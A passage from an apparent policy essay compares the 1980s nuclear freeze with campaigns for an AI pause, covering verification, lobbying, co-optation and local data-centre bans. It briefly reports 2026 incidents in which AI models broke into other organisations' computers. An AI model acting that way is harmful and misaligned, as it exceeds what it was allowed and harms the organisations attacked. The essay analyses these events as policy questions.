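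Supporters of the nuclear freeze could tolerate a little cheating, because a few hidden warheads would hardly have added to such large arsenals. Cheating would matter more under an AI pause, because a single secret training run could produce a model better than any permitted one, and its owner could copy it at once. Twenty thousand chips are probably too few to train such a model now, but they may be enough in a few years.

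Scher would therefore monitor people as well as machines. He lists 28 possible checks, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and inspections at short notice. Some of these have precedents. The American financial regulator has paid whistleblowers over $2 billion since 2010, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site, although none has ever done so. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut research on the most advanced AI to 1–10 per cent of its former level, but calls this speculative.

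### Money, incidents and party politics

A nuclear freeze would have cost weapons contractors some business and saved taxpayers money, but a halt to AI development would cause financial losses for far more people. According to McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest over $700 billion in 2026, most of it in AI infrastructure. That is nearly four times the projected cost of Reagan's whole strategic programme for 1982–87, without adjusting for inflation. Axios reports that about 40 per cent of the value of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, so a pause could also hurt people with ordinary pensions.

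Congress paid for the MX missile and for nuclear tests, and activists had their clearest successes when it stopped paying. AI companies mostly use private money, which Congress cannot cut from a budget, so it would have to regulate the companies instead, over the opposition of their lobbyists.

One of Harrison's readers, Mikhail Samin, thought this ruined the comparison. He expected companies to spend possibly tens of billions of dollars on lobbying if they had to. Harrison replied that actual spending was in the hundreds of millions, about as much as other industries had spent and still lost. Samin himself put all technology lobbying in the United States in 2023 at $957 million. But both men wrote before the investment boom of 2026, and companies with more to lose will presumably spend more.

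AI campaigners have an advantage over the freeze movement because they can point to visible incidents. No nuclear weapon had been used in war since 1945, so the freeze movement relied on films, books and alarming remarks by officials. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Axios reports that Altman described one such break-in as the first he had felt "viscerally", and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. The pause was brief, involved only one company and was not caused by protest.

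But people can draw different conclusions from the same incident. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws called the break-ins a "warning shot", but their remedy was safety laws rather than a pause. Another of Harrison's readers, Michael Dello, doubted that people would always get a second chance with AI. He wrote that people had used fossil fuels and nuclear weapons for years before trying to restrict them, but that it might be too late to restrict a sufficiently powerful AI after its first use.

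Democrats and Republicans have not yet divided over AI as clearly as they had over the freeze by 1983, when nearly all House Democrats supported it and most Republicans opposed it. Groups ranging from teachers' unions to Christian conservatives have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) describes a meeting at the Vatican where religious leaders and Nobel laureates asked governments to halt both the nuclear and the AI arms races, and asked the public to mobilise.

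People who agree that AI is dangerous may still disagree about China, however. The conservative group Humans First calls its platform "America First AI Policy", according to Gold, and wants export controls. Those controls would slow China while leaving American companies free to continue, so they fit the goal of winning the race better than the goal of a bilateral freeze.

### Has co-optation begun?

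Co-optation means taking over a movement's language, aims or supporters without granting its central demand, and it does not require bad faith. The comparisons in this table are inferred from what each text or project would do and are not evidence of anyone's motives.

| Form | In 1982–83 | In AI it would be | Nearest case by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diluted resolution | A House "freeze" that let new weapons go ahead until both sides agreed | A "pause" law that stops no current training | None |
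| Adopted language | The Jackson–Warner "freeze", to follow an American build-up | Support for a pause under conditions that nobody can yet meet | Anthropic's June statement and "Pacing the Frontier" |
| Rival technical promise | SDI | A technology that would supposedly make a pause unnecessary | AI systems that do safety research or find security flaws |

Congress had not passed any pause by early December, not even a diluted one, but a diluted resolution would be easy to write. Members could keep the Sanders–Casar bill's ban on superintelligence, which no company admits to violating, and drop its pause on other advanced AI. They could also set a high limit on training computation. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals to prohibit training runs above a certain number of calculations, and the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. A legislator could call any of these limits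 a pause, including one that no company had yet reached.

It is easier to find an AI company adopting the language of a pause. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. TechCentral.ie's headline, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), overstated this, since Anthropic wanted the option to pause and had not called for a pause. According to Lawfare, Anthropic also expected to slow down or pause if its closest competitors verifiably did the same. Until then it could continue developing AI, as the United States could have continued building nuclear weapons under the Jackson–Warner resolution.

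"Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July, fits the definition better because its signers came from across the industry. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they were not yet asking any company to slow down. "They don't want a pause," said Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

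Within a week, the Democratic congressman Gottheimer had endorsed the petition. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), he cited the break-ins and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road". Politicians could now respond to fears about AI by supporting the companies' own employees, without taking a position on a pause.

Some signatories wanted more than the statement asked for. Leo Gao, for example, called for a coordinated slowdown when he signed. The software engineer Robert O'Callahan rejected the charge of ulterior motives, writing in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he had signed because he agreed with the statement and that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. That is a good answer to people who accuse the signatories of marketing, but the statement could still co-opt the pause campaigns, because sincere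 people can also draw support towards a weaker demand.

The signatories also did not represent most of their colleagues. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) reproduced a count in which about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff had signed on the first day. The totals came from LinkedIn, so they are approximate.

SDI has no close match in AI, and the closest candidate is the hope that AI will solve its own safety problems. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes an experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week, while a team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent. Anthropic also reports that one of its models found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks.

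Like SDI, this work offers protection that does not depend on a rival's promises. Unlike SDI, some of it already exists, although the supervision method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic also wants the option of a pause, partly to give safety research time to catch up, and does not present this work as a substitute for one. The work would become more like SDI if a president or a company used it to argue that nobody needed to stop.

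Like SDI, Krueger's special chips are a technical promise, but they would enforce the campaigners' demand instead of replacing it. Both share the weakness that people have to believe engineers can deliver them.

Partial adoption can also be read as progress. A verifiable pause needs the tools that "Pacing the Frontier" asks governments to build, so a campaigner could support the statement as a first step. The history of the freeze gives this reading some support. Western governments could not easily withdraw the zero option once Gorbachev accepted it, although its main author had expected Moscow to refuse. Anthropic's conditional promise could work the same way. If its competitors agreed to stop and inspectors could confirm that they had, the company would have to pause or explain publicly why it would not.

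The opposite outcome is just as easy to imagine. Nobody has set a deadline for building the tools, and the companies can go on training while governments discuss them. The House resolution of 1983 similarly left negotiators to decide "when and how" to freeze. Progress and co-optation would look much alike until the tools existed and it became clear whether the signatories would use them.

### Low salience and local bans

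The freeze had broad support, but few people thought nuclear war was the country's main problem. That pattern is only partly repeating with AI. AI and data centres together seem to have mattered far more to voters in November 2026 than war did in 1982, although many voters may have been thinking of electricity bills. Support for a pause may therefore be as shallow as support for the freeze was. To test this better, pollsters could ask an open question about the country's most important problem and count answers about AI safety, jobs and data centres separately.

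Candidates can meanwhile respond to the part of the issue that voters feel most strongly about. A governor who halts data-centre permits may win over people who also want an AI pause, without taking a position on the pause itself. This would co-opt those supporters only if they stopped pressing for a pause, and it is too early to know whether they will stop.

The local bans are binding, unlike the freeze referendums, but they restrict construction, not AI development. Some also leave room for large projects. Four Ohio communities set the limit at 25 megawatts, and by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, a site just under that limit could hold nearly 25,000 H100s.

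A closer precedent is the fight over where to base the MX missile, in which some of the peace groups' allies probably cared more about their land than about nuclear strategy. The dispute over basing helped reduce the number of MX missiles planned, but the United States still deployed other new missiles at sea. An AI company that cannot build a data centre in Ohio can likewise try another state or country, and American inspectors would find it harder to monitor a data centre abroad.
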